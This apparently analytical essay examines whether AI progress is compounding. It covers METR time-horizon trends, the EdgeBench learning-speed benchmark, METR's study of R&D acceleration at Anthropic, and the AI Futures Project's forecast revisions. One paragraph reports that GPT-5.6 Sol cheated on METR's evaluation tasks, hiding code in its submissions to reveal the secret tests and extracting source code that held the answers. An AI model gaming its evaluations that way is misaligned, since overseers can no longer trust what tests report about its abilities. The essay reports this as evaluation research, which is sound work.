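In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling time on the old and new tasks for different starting dates.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
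|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trend since 2023 is therefore a doubling about every four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days (10.6-fold to 4.8-fold growth per year). The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

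Some of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes lower the early points and raise the late ones, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In both versions, the doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024. Epoch AI tested how well several curves predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the time horizon, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. That explanation fits a single speed-up better than steady compounding.

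METR fits an exponential curve to its data. For models released up to March 2025, this curve matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the S-shaped curve that other researchers have fitted to its data because it sees no sign of a slowdown. Without one, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

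### Models that outgrow the test

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

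The new figure was also much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR has few tasks long enough to test such models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those.

In May 2026, when METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At that length, a single broken task or a wrong estimate of how long a task would take a person can change the result a lot.

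Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating on a 20-hour task doesn't show that a model can do 20 hours of work, so the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

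In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The time horizon is therefore good evidence of exponential growth up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the months since then, when a compounding process should have been easiest to see.

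### Newer agents learn faster

Time horizons measure what a model can do, but the claim about learning from text concerns how fast a model improves. *EdgeBench* compared this speed across releases by measuring how much each agent improved in its first two hours on a task. A newer model might score higher only because it knows more at the start, so *EdgeBench* used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts all scored around 7 points out of 100.

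The average two-hour gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which would imply a doubling every 74 days. The researchers fitted a line to the two best models at each release date and found a slower doubling, about every three months. At that rate the gain would have grown 5.4-fold over the same period, so the eightfold figure somewhat overstates the trend.

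Later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, so they seem to have made better use of each piece of feedback. More attempts alone don't explain the newer agents' gains, because newer models submitted more work for grading only in the GPT family.

The evidence covers only 18 of the benchmark's 134 tasks and about seven months, long enough for between two and three doublings. The line is fitted to the leading models, so it shows how fast the best developers are progressing, not how fast a typical model improves. The two-hour limit is also clock time, so a model that writes code faster can do more work without learning more from each result.

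The trend can't last long on this scale. The best agent started at 7, so it can gain at most 93 points. If it gains 30 points in two hours, that gain can double once more, to 60, but a second doubling would push its score past the maximum of 100.

### Different models, each built by people

Every point on these charts is a separate model whose weights normally stay fixed after release. If METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 again in the same harness, it should again measure a time horizon of about five hours, however many conversations the model has had since. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 as a new model; it is not GPT-5-Codex after practice on the 18 tasks. Within its own run, each agent in *EdgeBench* improved more slowly as time went on.

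Developers also add computing power, data and better methods between models, and growing inputs can produce exponential progress on their own, as they do in pretraining. The time horizon has doubled steadily for six years, which shows that this process can continue for years but doesn't show that any system in it learned at an exponential rate.

Compounding would show up as progress beyond what growth in computing and human research explains. Suppose those two inputs double an ability every seven months. If AI then makes the whole process twice as fast, the next doubling takes three and a half months. If the better model speeds up the process again, the following doubling takes even less time.

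AI research is done largely at a code terminal. If AI agents did all of it, a company and its models would together come close to the strongest version of the claim, because what they learned from text would produce a successor that learned faster. How much AI speeds up AI research is therefore the main link between the trends across models and whether one system could improve exponentially.

### Measuring the effect on research

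The obvious test is to randomly assign programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. METR ran such an experiment, but METR (2026) reported in February that the experiment no longer gave reliable results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured effect too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

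Another approach starts from how much code a company produces. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code is worth as much as before. For example, if a researcher's total output grows with the cube root of the code written, eight times as much code doubles that output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Agents may well write longer code than people would, in which case eight times as many lines is less than eight times as much work.

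Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments need computing as well as labour. If progress depends on the square root of each, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only 41%.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the pace of progress at the company, with access that outsiders rarely get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

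METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

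The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index had understated how fast Anthropic was improving before. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The estimated speedup also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models don't fit that account, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

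According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speedup, it contributes a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). If the true speedup is 1.4, the same share gives a factor of only 1.3.

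Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

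The finding also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks it already has, though she took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

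Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The study doesn't establish that it compounds, because one comparison of two periods can't show whether progress that has become twice as fast will stay at the new pace or keep accelerating.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded to the study more visibly than any other forecasting group. In that scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

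For most of 2026 the group thought this was too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of that pace, AI would have gone from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected it to take longer, because computing and research staff would grow more slowly.

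The group then moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

In August the group changed its forecasting method, though its dates hardly moved. It had relied on METR's time horizon, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the weaknesses of this approach huge. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the time horizon should grow faster than exponentially as models improve, and the forecast dates depend heavily on the answer.

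They added two other approaches, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second assumes that the speedup minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. For example, if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the speedup minus one is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, so programmers work three times as fast as they would without AI.

METR's study led to a much larger change. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The update also gave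 a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The study was the biggest reason for the change. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 from AI by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model.

Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
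|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| The trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
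| An exponential extrapolation of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from the same company, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

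Some of these dates don't depend on compounding. The straight-line extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speedup from automation, and still gives 2027 for a superhuman researcher. The forecast for AI that beats top experts at almost everything depends more on compounding, because the group expects automated researchers to shorten the remaining steps.

Their full model gives a later date when they also assume that AI's contribution was only 1.2 in May. The date is later because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, though rapid, is slower than the rise in most of the simulated histories that reach 1.7 by November.

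Two points are in any case too few to establish a trend. The extra speed from AI would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in those six months. If that extra speed grew by the same factor again by May 2027, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as without AI. If it grew by the same amount, progress would be 2.2 times as fast. If the causes of the recent rise have run out, progress would still be 1.7 times as fast.

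### A gain that happens once

The blogger nostalgebraist argues for the last of these possibilities in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. This reflected faster progress at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. The scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster only about a year later, also by a factor of about two.

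The usual explanation for the change at OpenAI is that the company had begun large-scale reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason. Nobody credits AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much with research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later change shouldn't have the same cause. If research were compounding, one might expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace, but each company sped up only once.

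Expanding reinforcement learning can't keep bringing such gains once it uses a large share of a company's computing power. The trend in *EdgeBench* begins in September 2025, so the same expansion could also have contributed to the faster learning that *EdgeBench* found.

The argument explains the timing well, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, and its researchers had seen evidence about training and computing that nostalgebraist had not. Both explanations could also be true. Reinforcement learning might have produced better coding agents, which then began to speed up research.

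A one-time gain and compounding lead to different predictions for 2027. OpenAI's progress was roughly steady after the jump in 2024. If Anthropic's index also continues in a straight line at its new slope, that would favour a one-time gain. If the slope keeps rising while computing grows no faster than before, compounding would be the better explanation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

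### The case for slower progress

Several forecasters expected slower progress, mostly before the latest results. In August 2025, Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing any very large jump. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but much slower than the fastest progress that had seemed possible.

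The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes much of the rapid growth in 2024 and 2025 to the expansion of reinforcement learning. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and 2027, but it said growth could accelerate instead if models became useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies. METR's study suggests that models have begun to do this at Anthropic.

Kwa built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model. In February 2026, it predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. By July, Kwa was arguing that coding agents had already more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, so the 2032 forecast may not reflect Kwa's later view.

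Cautious forecasts have held up poorly this year. Cotra's estimate for the time horizon and Greenblatt's for the speed of research both look too low. The AI Futures Project spent months moving its predicted dates later, then returned to the earlier dates.

The better argument for slower progress is that the measures may exaggerate how useful the models are. Most of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. Research depends on this kind of work as well as on code. A model can save researchers a lot of time without meeting that standard, but to automate research fully, it would have to do the parts of the job that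 benchmarks don't measure.
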